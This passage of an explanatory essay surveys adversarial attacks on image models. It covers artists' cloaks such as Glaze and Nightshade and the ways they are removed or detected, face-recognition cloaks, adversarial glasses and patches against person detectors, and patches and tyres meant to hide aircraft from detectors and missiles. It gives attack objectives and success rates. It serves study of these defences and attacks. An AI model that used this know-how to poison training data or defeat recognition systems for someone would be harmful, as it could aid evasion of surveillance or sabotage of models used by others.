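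Even so, free software can undo most of the cloaks' protection in a few minutes. Glaze's first score, for a forger who ignores the cloak, is also higher than its makers' tests would suggest. Hönig and colleagues measured 26.5%, whereas they calculated that the original evaluation implied at most 10%. They attribute the difference to small variations in the fine-tuning software, which artists cannot control. The script they received from the Glaze team used an older version of Stable Diffusion and made worse imitations even from unprotected art.

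The judges were ordinary viewers, not artists. Most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose the tools' limits. Ordinary viewers are reasonable judges for this question, because an artist can lose work to an imitation that satisfies potential customers, even if other artists would spot it. But the viewers judged only the imitations, so the study doesn't show what customers think of cloaked originals.

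Protection also varied greatly between artists. After noisy upscaling, the score against Glaze was 21% for one contemporary artist and 56% for another. The cloaks worked best for artists whom the model imitated badly even without a cloak, and the tools gave no way to check this in advance. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) aims to predict protection and tailor it to the artwork.

### The Glaze team's replies

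The Glaze team had already objected that IMPRESS, an earlier removal method, was tested with automated scores instead of human judges, and that it did little against protected work by artists who weren't famous enough to be in the model's original training data. Hönig and colleagues addressed the first objection with their user study. On the second, noisy upscaling scored 43.5% for contemporary artists and 42.2% for historical ones, so its success did not depend on fame.

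Hönig and colleagues told the toolmakers about their results before publishing, and the Glaze team responded with version 2.1. According to the Glaze website, this version includes changes "to resist a new attack", while the later version 2.2 mainly adds support for newer graphics cards. Hönig and colleagues accept that 2.1 targets their methods, but an update does not protect older copies of artworks already saved in web archives or on forgers' computers.

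Shan and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a future countermeasure might expose pictures cloaked today, and they offered their cloaking tool, Glaze, as a stopgap until laws catch up. A stopgap has some value if most forgers never bother to remove the cloaks. Hönig and colleagues reply that tools for removing them already existed when the cloaks were released, so forgers may have bypassed the protection from the start. They also warn that artists who trust a weak cloak may publish work they would otherwise have held back, and end up worse off than with no cloak.

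### Would a more visible cloak have survived?

Shan and colleagues ran their countermeasure tests at 0.05, so we can't tell from those tests what a cloak of 0.1 or 0.2 could withstand. Hönig and colleagues used Glaze at its highest intensity and gave Mist and Anti-DreamBooth a budget of 8/255. They thought Glaze's images looked no more altered than the other two tools' images, and sometimes less.

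Mist and Anti-DreamBooth protected better than Glaze when the forger took no countermeasures, scoring 14.2% and 16.7% against Glaze's 26.5% (lower is better). After noisy upscaling, they did slightly worse than Glaze. If their changes were more visible, the extra visibility helped only against forgers who took no countermeasures. The three tools also work in different ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

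The most direct evidence comes from two updates released around the time of the study. Glaze 2.0 made more visible changes and spread them evenly over the picture, and the second version of Mist also left visible marks. Hönig and colleagues tried noisy upscaling on both. It removed the marks, and the imitations were as good as before. However, they tested only one artist, who has a cartoon-like style, and judged the results themselves instead of repeating the user study.

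*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that a forger can remove protection with ordinary models that redraw one picture as another, without a purpose-built removal method. The paper covers both visible and invisible protective changes, and predicts that the threat will grow as these models improve. Other researchers are still trying to strengthen the protection, as in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026).

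A cloak would have to work if it changed the picture enough. If an artist paints a black rectangle over half the picture, for example, an upscaler can only guess what was underneath. Among less extreme changes, a stronger cloak should still force the forger to add more noise, which also destroys some of the brushwork that the forger wants to copy. But the forger chooses the amount of noise after seeing the cloak, can try several amounts, and can use a generator to fill in plausible detail. Neither research group tested removal while increasing the budget step by step, so their results don't show how strong a cloak must be to resist it. The required strength is probably above the settings that Hönig and colleagues tried, and two thirds of artists already refused to post images cloaked at a setting of 0.2.

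### Nightshade: damaging the model for everyone

The same Chicago laboratory also built Nightshade. Glaze protects one artist from someone who fine-tunes a model on that artist's work, while Nightshade is meant to damage the general model for all its users, so that companies have a reason not to train on pictures without permission. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) alters pictures of one thing so that their features resemble those of another. If a company trains a model on enough pictures of cars with the features of cows, the model draws cows when a user asks for cars.

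In that example, 50 altered pictures gave a high chance of success against SDXL, then the newest Stable Diffusion model. Fewer than 100 were enough to control what the model produced for a prompt. A simpler version of the attack, which puts the wrong captions on ordinary pictures, needed 500 to 1,000.

One reason so few altered pictures can affect a model trained on hundreds of millions is that they mainly have to outweigh other pictures of the same subject. In LAION-Aesthetic, a training set of 600 million captioned images, the word "dragon" appears in 0.049% of the captions, or about 294,000. That is still far more than 100, but ordinary pictures of dragons differ so much that their effects on the model partly cancel, while the altered ones all push it in the same direction, like the coordinated pixel changes in the linear example at the start. The number needed presumably rises with the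 number of clean pictures of the subject, so a company that updates a model on a small new collection is probably more exposed than one that trains from scratch on everything.

The damage also spreads to related subjects. Altered pictures of "fantasy art" affected the images generated from prompts for dragons and for Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist. After about 250 attacks on different subjects, the model could no longer draw meaningful images for any prompt. If each attack took 100 pictures, that would be 25,000 pictures, or 0.004% of LAION-Aesthetic.

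At that stage, Nightshade is a denial of service, since nobody can use the model. But someone using Nightshade can't ignore visibility as a sponge attacker can, because a company can inspect every picture before training on it, and the harm comes only after a long and expensive training run. The company can also keep its previous model and go back to it. The altered pictures therefore have to go unnoticed for much longer than a sponge input does.

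### What a training set's filters would catch

Shan and colleagues explain that the collectors of these datasets do little checking beyond removing pictures whose captions are too short or don't match. Such a filter easily catches the simple version of the attack, in which a picture of a cat has a caption about a dog. A badly speckled picture of a car with the caption "a car" might well pass, because the caption is correct. But LAION-Aesthetic is a selection of attractive images, and obvious speckle could get a picture excluded. Nightshade's subtle changes are meant to pass both the caption check and the selection for image quality.

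A trained detector can find and remove the protective changes that Glaze and Nightshade make to pictures. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) ran the public protection tools on its own pictures to produce as many altered examples as it needed for training. Its model learned the traces these tools leave, and can estimate the pattern added to a new picture and remove it. The model recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones. Foerster and colleagues say that it also removes the changes effectively for both tools, but their abstract gives no removal rate and no separate detection rate for Glaze.

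If the detector worked equally well on a company's own data, only 2 in 10,000 Nightshade pictures would go undetected. Artists would have to publish about 250,000 to get 50 into the training set. LightShed's code is available only to researchers, on request, but a company could follow the same method because the protection tools are public.

An earlier test was more encouraging for Glaze's users. Shan and colleagues tried to detect cloaked pictures by comparing them with 20 known originals by the same artist, and found fewer than 53% of them. Their detector looked for anything unusual, whereas LightShed learned from the tools' own output. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) suggests why software can detect changes that people miss. Both Glaze and Nightshade add energy along the directions in which a picture already has most of its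 detail, so the change blends in visually. But each tool also alters the balance of coarse and fine detail in its own way, which software can measure.

Detection can help an artist who only wants to stay out of the training data. If a company discards every picture that shows signs of Nightshade, the artist has succeeded, and a more conspicuous alteration would work even better. The protection fails if the company instead removes the alterations and trains on the pictures. Hanna Foerster, LightShed's first author, said in a University of Cambridge announcement that artists who use such tools are "still at risk" of this. Someone who wants to imitate a particular artist's style has a strong reason to remove the alterations.

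### Watermarks, small pictures and opt-outs

Many artists already use visible methods to protect their work. Over 80% of artists in the Glaze survey said they had added watermarks or posted at reduced resolution, which Shan and colleagues consider more disruptive to the viewer than a cloak. Neither they nor Hönig and colleagues measured how well these methods prevent imitation, so any comparison with cloaks has to rely partly on reasoning about how fine-tuning works.

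Posting artworks at low resolution probably does little to prevent imitation. Hönig and colleagues cropped their training pictures to 512 by 512 pixels and still got good imitations. A picture 1,000 pixels square has 97% fewer pixels than one 6,000 pixels square, but still almost four times as many as those crops. To make fine-tuning difficult, an artist would have to post something close to a thumbnail, from which customers could hardly judge the work. A forger could still enlarge the thumbnail, though the upscaler would have to generate brushwork that the thumbnail doesn't show. Posting a small file does make it harder for someone to steal the original image and sell good prints of it.

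A watermark might give more protection. A model trained on noisy pictures learned to draw noise, so one trained on 20 pictures with the same watermark would probably reproduce some of it, which would slightly spoil the imitations and show where they came from. A forger can crop out a signature in the corner, or use an editing model to paint over a mark in the middle. Painting over the mark takes more work and may damage the picture, but a mark across the middle also does the most to spoil the artist's own work.

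Visitors may mistake a strong cloak for a flaw in the artwork, but they understand what a watermark is for. A watermark is also less likely to give artists false confidence, because they can see roughly what protection it provides.

Other measures do not alter the picture. Artists can join an opt-out list, and website owners can ask crawlers not to collect the site's pictures. Shan and colleagues proposed Nightshade partly because companies can ignore such requests and nobody can verify that they comply.

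| Measure | What a customer sees | Effect on a forger | Main cost to the artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze at 0.05 | A slight change | Hinders direct training; noisy upscaling removed most of the effect even at the highest setting | Some image quality, a few minutes per picture |
| Cloak at 0.2 | An obvious change with no obvious purpose | Little better without removal; not tested with it | Two thirds of artists would not post the picture |
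| Watermark | An obvious mark with a clear purpose | Probably spoils some imitations; the forger can remove it with effort | Part of the picture is hard to see |
| Low resolution | Less detail | Small unless the picture is tiny | Customers can't examine the work closely |
| Opt-out request | The original picture | None if the forger ignores it | Almost none |

An artist can combine these measures, for example by posting a small watermarked picture with an opt-out request and sending the full version to customers who ask. Unlike a cloak, this keeps the detailed file away from strangers, but people who might have hired the artist first see a degraded version of the work.

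## Avoiding face recognition with cloaks, glasses and clothing

A surveillance system may perform three tasks when someone walks past its camera. A person detector, such as YOLO, detects that someone is there. A face detector finds the face. A matcher then compares the face with photographs of known people to find a likely name. People have tried to defeat each of these steps, with measures that range from faintly altering their online photographs to wearing a mask.

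*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) describes how face recognition systems match photographs. A system compares a new picture, called the probe, with a gallery of photographs of identified people, which may come from passports or social media. A neural network called the feature extractor turns each face into a list of numbers, and the system finds the gallery photographs whose numbers are closest to the probe's. Rank-1 accuracy is how often the closest photograph shows the right person. Rank-50 accuracy is how often the right person is among the 50 closest, which matters more to police who want a list of suspects.

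An attack that defeats one recognition task can leave others working. The matching systems in *LowKey* first detect a face rather than a body, so a shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector would not stop them from identifying the wearer.

### Cloaks for faces

Before it built Glaze, the Chicago laboratory had made a similar tool for portraits. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, alter a person's photographs before publication so that a company collecting them learns the wrong features for that person. For each photograph x, Fawkes takes a photograph x_T of somebody whose features are very different, and tries to

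minimise the distance between Φ(x + δ) and Φ(x_T) over all δ with DSSIM(x + δ, x) < ρ.

Φ is the feature extractor, and DSSIM measures how much the visible structure of two images differs. When a street camera later records the person's real face, the face's features don't resemble those stored under their name, so the closest match should be someone else.

Cloaks with a budget of ρ = 0.007, which Shan and colleagues call barely detectable, always worked when the user and the company had the same feature extractor. Shan and colleagues also used an extractor hardened by adversarial training to cloak 50 photographs of one co-author, which they uploaded to services run by Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. None of the three recognised that person in 32 uncloaked photographs. Cloaks made with an ordinary extractor protected the co-author from Amazon only 34% of the time and from Face++ not at all.

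LowKey, the tool that Cherepanova and colleagues built, has no target person. It pushes the features of the altered photograph x′ as far as it can from those of the original, x. Leaving out some scaling and the cropping of the face, it tries to

maximise the average over i of ½[ ‖fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)‖² + ‖fᵢ(G(x′)) − fᵢ(x)‖² ] − α × LPIPS(x′, x).

Using four different feature extractors, fᵢ, helps the change work on an unfamiliar one. G blurs the picture, so the change must also work after blurring. The last term penalises visible damage but sets no fixed limit on it.

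Cherepanova and colleagues protected the gallery photographs of 100 out of 530 celebrities, then tried to identify those 100 from unaltered photographs. For Amazon's service, they also added a million photographs of other people. The table shows how often each service recognised the protected celebrities.

| Gallery photographs | Amazon, rank-1 | Amazon, rank-50 | Microsoft, rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
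| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Fawkes, highest setting | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Fawkes did far worse here than in its makers' test, possibly in part because of the scoring. Amazon's service normally reports a match only above a certain similarity, so a cloak can succeed by lowering the similarity a little. This test counted the closest photograph, however weak the match. The figures are for the services as they were in 2020 and early 2021, and don't show what the same companies' software can do now.

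Both cloaks were visible at these settings. Cherepanova and colleagues say that Fawkes added marks such as moustaches or lines on the nose, while LowKey changed the texture of the skin and added spots. They suspect that nobody can fool a modern face recognition system without a visible change.

### Did stronger cloaks protect better?

Against the systems of the time, less visible changes gave less protection. When Cherepanova and colleagues raised LowKey's penalty for visible damage from 0.05 to 0.08, Amazon's rank-50 accuracy on protected people rose from 2.4% to 17.2%. They also tested full-size photographs of ten people, which are harder to protect, and varied the number of steps in the attack, where more steps allow larger changes.

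| Steps | Amazon, rank-1 | Amazon, rank-50 | Microsoft, rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 89.0% | 98.5% | 86.0% |
| 10 | 63.0% | 94.5% | 75.5% |
| 20 | 34.0% | 59.5% | 30.5% |
| 30 | 20.5% | 36.5% | 12.7% |
| 40 | 14.5% | 36.0% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 11.0% | 32.5% | 0.0% |

Steps beyond 30 added little protection against appearing in a list of 50 suspects. Publishing fewer photographs helped more and doesn't reduce image quality. With five gallery photographs per person instead of about 17, Amazon's rank-50 accuracy at the strongest setting fell from 32.5% to 11%.

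Shan and colleagues found a similar effect when the company's model was much more robust than the one used to make the cloak. Protection fell to 64%, but returned to 100% once the DSSIM budget exceeded 0.01. Users would have to know before publishing their photographs that they needed the stronger setting, but they usually can't see the company's model.

### Photographs that outlive their cloaks

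*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested both tools at their strongest settings against later models. In each of 20 trials, one of 530 celebrities cloaked all of their photographs in the gallery. The tools worked well against an older model, which misidentified that person 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for people without protection.

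The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially affected only the model it was built on. An update in April 2021 fooled several established models but failed on MagFace, a face recognition model published the month before. LowKey fooled MagFace, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then adapted CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, to recognise faces. The adapted model misidentified LowKey's users only 16% of the time, even though it had not been trained to resist LowKey.

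A company that doesn't want to wait for better models can use the cloaking tools itself. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran them on photographs of other people and trained a model to give the cloaked and uncloaked versions similar features. The model's error rate was no higher for people who had cloaked their photographs than for anyone else. Such training is easier than ordinary adversarial training because a cloak that has already been applied cannot adapt to the new model.

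The company can also avoid lower accuracy on the rest of the public by running its most accurate model first and using the robust one only when the first model's confidence is low. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that fewer than 2% of unaltered photographs went through both models.

Updating the cloak does not protect photographs that are already online. In one test, users had cloaked half their pictures with the first version of Fawkes and half with the second. The second version alone had fooled the model every time, but with this mix the model made errors on only 6% of the users' new photographs. A single uncloaked photograph greatly reduced the protection. A company could also rely on pictures published before 2020, when nobody had these tools, and these stay useful for years because faces change slowly.

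So allowing a larger perturbation protected against the models available at the time but not against later ones. Resisting unknown future models would probably take an even larger perturbation, and nobody can say in advance how large. A person whose cloak fails can be recognised wherever there is a camera, which is a broader harm than the extra imitations of one style that an artist may face if theirs fails.

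Software can also detect cloaks, which reveals that the user is trying to avoid face recognition. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of 25 people, and it detected 99.8% of the strongest Fawkes cloaks on pictures of 20 other people, with almost no false alarms. It still detected 98.4% at the weakest setting. A fainter cloak therefore protects the user less, and software can still detect it. The researchers warn that police might take an interest in people who try to evade recognition this way.

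### Printed glasses

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that people who alter their appearance in front of a camera can change their disguise when the recognition system changes, which gives them an advantage over people who alter photographs. But if the camera's owner keeps the recording, they can run a better model on it years later, when the disguise in it can no longer be changed, just as with an old cloaked photograph.

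In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues first showed why a faint change to the whole face would not work in person. Changing image files by an average of 1.7 brightness levels out of 255 fooled a face recognition network every time, but printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels. They therefore put larger changes on spectacle frames, which covered about 6.5% of the face image.

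Each pattern was for one wearer. With X as a set of photographs of that person, y as their name and L as the loss, the method tries to

maximise the sum over x in X of L(x + δ, y), minus κ₁ × TV(δ) and κ₂ × NPS(δ).

TV is high when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and NPS is high when the pattern contains colours a printer cannot reproduce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set the weights of these penalties. Using many photographs and shifting the frames slightly in each round keeps the pattern effective despite small movements. Sharif and colleagues printed the pattern on glossy paper for about 22 cents and fixed it to real frames.

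Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with neutral expressions. They had full access to the two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. The table shows how often the networks misidentified the wearers.

| Wearer | Network with 10 people | Network with 143 people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% |
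| B | 97.2% | 100% |
| C | 0% | 100% |
| C, larger frames | 80% | not tested |

C was the only researcher in the smaller network's training photographs who wore glasses, so that network may have learned to associate glasses with him. Frames covering 10% of the image overcame this where smaller frames had not, but Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that the larger frames were more conspicuous.

The test counted only the network's top answer, so C's name might still have appeared on a shortlist. These success rates are also ten years old and were measured under cooperative conditions, though *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) still lists such frames as a typical attack through a camera.

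Researchers also disagree about whether the frames are conspicuous. Sharif and colleagues chose glasses because people wear them anyway, and argue that a wearer could plausibly blame a failed match on chance. Shan and colleagues class the same glasses with "fairly obvious and conspicuous accessories". The work described here did not test either claim on passers-by. Such a test should measure whether the disguise looks suspicious, as Gilmer and colleagues suggest, because a guard who has never seen the wearer's bare face cannot compare it with the disguised one.

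### Patterns against person detectors

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) tried to hide the whole person from the detector YOLOv2. Their patch is a printed square about 40 centimetres wide, held in front of the body. YOLOv2 gives every box it predicts an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain anything) and a score for each class. They trained the patch much as Brown and colleagues trained theirs, but pasted it onto images of people and adjusted its pixels to lower the chosen score.

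| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Trained to lower the "person" score | 77.6% |
| Trained to lower both scores | 39.3% |
| Trained to lower objectness | 26.5% |

Lowering only the "person" score tended to make the detector classify the person as something else, and one patch trained on both scores resembled a teddy bear. These figures are for patches pasted into image files. Thys and colleagues also filmed a printed patch and report that it seemed to work quite well if the person held it in the right place, but they give no success rate. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

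A single detection may be enough to defeat the patch, as with the cars that remember road signs. If the camera gets five independent chances, a patch that works 73.5% of the time has about a 21% chance (0.735⁵) of hiding its carrier throughout. Consecutive frames look alike, so the chances are not independent, but if the pattern fails when the person turns, a single detection can still expose them.

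Thys and colleagues held up a board, but they expected that a T-shirt could also work. In 2020 Xu and colleagues printed one, using a model of how cloth wrinkles to design the pattern. They reported a success rate of 57% against YOLOv2 when they filmed people wearing it, compared with 74% on digital images. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) also describes camouflage made of separate patches for the face, arms and legs. Covering more of the body lets the attacker alter more pixels, but also makes the camouflage more noticeable to people.

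### Face paint and masks

The artist Adam Harvey's project CV Dazzle targeted the middle task, finding the face. Viola–Jones, the usual face detector at the time, relies on typical contrasts between neighbouring areas, such as eyes that are darker than the cheeks below them. Harvey studied the detector and designed make-up and hairstyles that break up these contrasts. Sharif and colleagues note that the results were conspicuous. Most modern face detectors use neural networks, which don't depend on the same hand-designed contrasts, so his early designs are mainly of historical interest. Glasses that shine near-infrared light into the camera were also meant to prevent face detection, but Sharif and colleagues call them neither inconspicuous nor deniable.

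Wearing a plain mask requires no knowledge of the face recognition software. In July 2020 NIST reported a test of 89 matching algorithms, written before the COVID-19 pandemic, on photographs with digitally added masks. The algorithms had to confirm that two pictures showed the same person, which is easier than finding one person in a large gallery. The most accurate algorithms failed on about 5% of masked faces, compared with 0.3% of unmasked ones, and many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20% to 50% of masked faces. Some newer algorithms that NIST tested later that year made far fewer errors.

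A mask thus gives only partial protection, and developers can train models to recognize masked faces, as they can with cloaked ones. But the remaining protection is harder to undo than a cloak's, because the photograph doesn't show the mouth or chin, and later software can use only the eyes, the forehead and whatever else the camera recorded. A cloaked photograph still contains the face, so a better model may recognize it.

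### The price of being noticed

Sharif and colleagues give the example of someone who wears heavy make-up to evade a bank's cameras but attracts the attention of bystanders or the police. Something similar reportedly happened in Romford, east London, in January 2019, during a police trial of live face recognition. According to British press reports, officers stopped a man because he had covered part of his face as he passed the cameras, photographed him, and fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour in the argument that followed.

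A simple calculation shows when this risk outweighs the benefit. Let r be the chance that the software still recognises the person, and s the chance that someone stops them and establishes who they are. If the two are independent, then

the chance of identification = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − s).

The figures below are invented for illustration:

| Measure | Software recognises them (r) | Someone stops them (s) | Identified |
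|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Discreet glasses | 20% | 2% | 22% |
| Mask, when nobody else wears one | 5% | 40% | 43% |
| Mask, when many people wear one | 5% | 2% | 7% |

The mask is better than the glasses at defeating the software, but its wearer is about twice as likely to be identified on an ordinary day. The trade-off is worse for someone who is not on any watch list, because being stopped has an immediate consequence and a match might not have had one.

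The law can limit what people wear to avoid identification. In England and Wales, the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, as amended, lets police order people to remove face coverings. An inspector or more senior officer must first authorise use of the power in an area, and the constable must reasonably believe that the person is wearing the item wholly or mainly to conceal their identity. Germany's federal assembly law bans people at open-air demonstrations from dressing in a way that is suited to preventing identification and, in the circumstances, meant to do so. Several German states have replaced this law with their own.

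How both laws apply depends on the wearer's purpose. A shirt whose only known use is to fool cameras is harder to explain innocently than a winter scarf or a medical mask, even though the shirt leaves the wearer's face visible to police.

### Safety in numbers

The last row of the table depends on what other people wear. If one person in a crowd of 1,000 wears a mask, a guard looking for someone with something to hide has one person to suspect. If 300 people wear masks, a guard who stops one of them at random has a 1 in 300 chance of stopping any particular wearer, and little reason to stop anyone. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a mask that covered half the face didn't make its wearer stand out, because so many other people wore one.

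The same safety is harder to get from adversarial patterns. Sharif and colleagues computed each pair of glasses for one face, so a crowd could not simply copy them. The patch by Thys and colleagues works for anyone, but if a thousand people wore it, the system's owner could collect enough examples to train a detector for the pattern, which would then single out its wearers. Software can also learn to recognise masks, but where masks are common, the owner learns very little about a person from detecting one.

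## Tyres and patterns on military aircraft

On 28 August 2023, a commercial satellite photographed a Russian Tu-95 bomber with car tyres laid across its wings and upper fuselage at Engels-2, an air base in Russia's Saratov region. Ukrainian drones had already attacked the base. Similar pictures spread online within days, and The Aviationist's *Satellite Imagery Shows Russian Tu-95 Bomber Covered With Car Tires* (2023) reported them on 3 September. The earliest images were too coarse to show what the dark covering was, and The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* explains that it was only later identified as tyres. Photographs of other aircraft types followed, including Tu-160 bombers and a Su-34 combat jet.

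A person who wears a mask past a camera may attract attention that they would otherwise have avoided. A bomber about 50 metres wide, parked in the open at a known base, is already easy to notice, so covering it with tyres or patterns draws little extra attention.

### What the tyres were for

In *Russia is covering aircraft with car tires*, a report for CNN, Cotovio and Mezzofiore could not verify why the tyres were there. The experts they cite suggested that the tyres might protect the aircraft against drones and also make them less visible. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian forces are using car tires to try and protect Tu-95 bombers* (2023) also gives protection against drones as the reason, citing Militarnyi, a Ukrainian military news site, which doubted that it would work because tyres burn easily and are hard to put out. The Aviationist's *Some Of The Russian Tu-95s Covered With Car Tires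 Miss Engines* (2023) reports that some of the covered bombers had no engines or propellers, which prompted further theories.

The other main explanation is that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles. Business Insider's *Russia is piling tires on top of its prized bombers, images show* (2023) suggested that they were a defence against Ukraine's Neptune, an anti-ship missile newly adapted to hit targets on land. The adapted Neptune reportedly has an infrared camera in its nose, as do the Storm Shadow missiles that Britain and France supplied. Near the end of its flight, such a missile compares the camera's image with stored data on its target. Tyres could prevent a match by changing the aircraft's appearance.

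In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tyres as an example in a public discussion of AI. If someone puts tyres on a plane's wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats this as confirmation of Russia's purpose. The Defense Post (2024) says only that confusing image-matching missiles is the likely aim, and Business Insider, more cautious still, reports her as saying that the tactic can have this effect. The cautious reading is right, because Moore's quoted words describe how models behave rather than Russia's motives, and she gave no test results.

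Other evidence makes deception more likely. Russia also painted the outlines of two Tu-95s on the ground at Engels, next to a real one covered in tyres, as Militarnyi's *Russians draw Tu-95MS strategic bombers at Engels air base* reported. Paint can't stop a drone, so whoever painted the outlines was trying to mislead observers or sensors overhead. Justin Bronk, an air power expert quoted in RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields* (2024), thought similar paintings at other airfields were probably meant to fool attack drones that recognise aircraft shapes with simple cameras.

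The missile explanation is better supported, because an official said the method can work and there was a second deception at the same base. The shield explanation has a plausible motive but no comparable support. The evidence for both is circumstantial, and the tyres may have served both purposes. Moore was describing pictures from above, presumably in visible light, whereas an infrared camera records heat. Rubber and metal warm and cool at different rates, so tyres might also break up the heat pattern, but none of these reports includes a measurement.

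### Patches designed to hide aircraft

Laying tyres on a wing requires no knowledge of how a model works. Researchers have also computed patterns for the same purpose. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, some of them from the Dutch defence ministry, did so in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020). They took the method that Thys and colleagues had used to hide people from the detector YOLOv2 and applied it to planes in satellite and aerial images. Because a plane can face any direction in these images, they rotated the patch at random during training, and the finished patterns were mostly circular.

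The table gives average precision (AP), which is high when a detector finds most of the planes with few false alarms. AP is 100% without a patch because the researchers counted the detector's own detections on the unaltered images as correct. Patch size is relative to the box around the plane.

| Patch | Width and height | AP, random noise | AP, trained pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the plane | 20% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
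| Small, on the plane | 10% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the plane | 20% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The small patch covers only 1% of the box. A less colourful version, meant to be harder for people and software to spot, was much less effective, and two smaller patches worked no better than one. A patch also has to be used at the size it was trained for. When Adhikari and colleagues shrank the large patch to the size of the small one, it lowered AP by 23.6 points more than noise did, compared with 56.2 points for the patch trained at that size.

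All of this work was digital. On a Tu-95, the small patch would be about 5 metres square, wider than the fuselage. In *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, Wise and Plested (2022) object that patches like these extend beyond the aircraft, and that patches this conspicuous are "unlikely to be used in a military context".

Wise and Plested tried to make patches that people would not notice. They computed a separate patch for each of five photographs of planes, and measured visibility as the colour distance between the patch and the part of the picture it replaced. A conspicuous patch reduced detection from almost 100% to 7.3%. Their less noticeable patches reduced it to 6.7%, with a colour distance about a third lower. In a shorter run, they devoted only one training round in four to deceiving the detector and the rest to appearance. The colour distance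 fell from 2,635 to 854, but detection rose from 10.9% to 67.6%.

A plain black square in the same place gave 69.5%, so the faintest patch was hardly better than a patch with no pattern. Black squares and random noise are the closest things to tyres in these studies, and both made planes harder to detect just by covering part of them. Tyres across both wings cover much more, which makes Moore's claim believable, though a missile's seeker may work quite differently from these detectors.

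### What happened to printed patches

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a test run for the RAND Corporation in the Californian desert. The researchers fixed printed patches, each 4 feet (1.2 metres) square, to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone, mostly at 400 feet. The patches had worked well digitally, but the researchers found no frame in which one worked as intended.

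The researchers suspect that scale caused the failure. One patch had been trained on satellite images at a size equivalent to 48 metres on the ground, then printed about 40 times smaller. In a digital check, shrinking a patch by about a tenth removed its effect. Other researchers usually train patches at different sizes, but most of these patches were not trained that way, so the failure is stronger evidence of careless scaling than of a problem with printed patterns in general.

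In *CBA*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) had far better results with scale models of aircraft. They put the pattern on the ground around the model, not on the aircraft itself. A pattern trained on one detector, SSD, lowered AP on 19 others from between 71% and 99.9% to between 0% and 34%. The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal, and a pattern trained on YOLOv2 lowered AP on YOLOv3 only from 89.7% to 87.9%. Their main comparison does not include a meaningless pattern of the same size, so some of the drop may come from any busy background. For a real bomber, the pattern would have to be roughly 50 metres across, and it would protect the aircraft only while parked there.

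Two studies from 2026 tested cars and other road vehicles. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) put printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on car roofs and filmed them from 40 and 60 metres up. The detector's average confidence fell to between 20% and 75% of its value for bare cars. In digital tests, a random pattern on the roof cut detection accuracy from 56% to 20%, and the trained pattern cut it to 6%. Woo and Lee compared the printed sheets only with bare cars, so much of the physical effect could come from covering the roof.

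*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) separated the two effects by testing a control decal of the same size. In simulation, the control accounted for between half and nine tenths of the detectors' failures. The adversarial decal did better against a model that labels every pixel, with a success rate of 69% from 19 to 30 metres up but only 4% from 50 to 63 metres. Printed decals had no detectable effect, but the test could only establish that the true rate was below 13.3%, which does not rule out the 12.1% found in simulation.

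Distance should be less of a problem on a bomber, because there is room for a bigger pattern. If a patch is s metres wide and each pixel of the image covers g metres of ground, then

pixels across the patch = s / g.

A 2-metre decal spans 36 pixels at 5.6 centimetres per pixel. A 10-metre patch spans the same number at 28 centimetres per pixel, which is close to the resolution of the satellite images that Hartnett and colleagues used. The pattern would still grow quickly in an approaching missile's field of view, so it would have to work at many sizes. None of these experiments used a full-size aircraft.

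### Why a bomber can afford to be conspicuous

*VFACamou* (2026), by contrast, argues that patterns people easily notice are difficult to use in practice, so its method for designing camouflage clothing tries to deceive both the detector and a human observer. Deceiving people is less useful for the bombers at Engels than for a soldier hiding in a wood, because anyone can buy a satellite picture of the base and count the aircraft.

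The air force needs the tyres to make an automatic weapon miss. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second covers its last 5 kilometres in 20 seconds, and if no operator is watching its camera, nobody can correct it in that time. The tyres have to work only for those seconds, because a person who studies the photographs the next day is too late to correct the missile.

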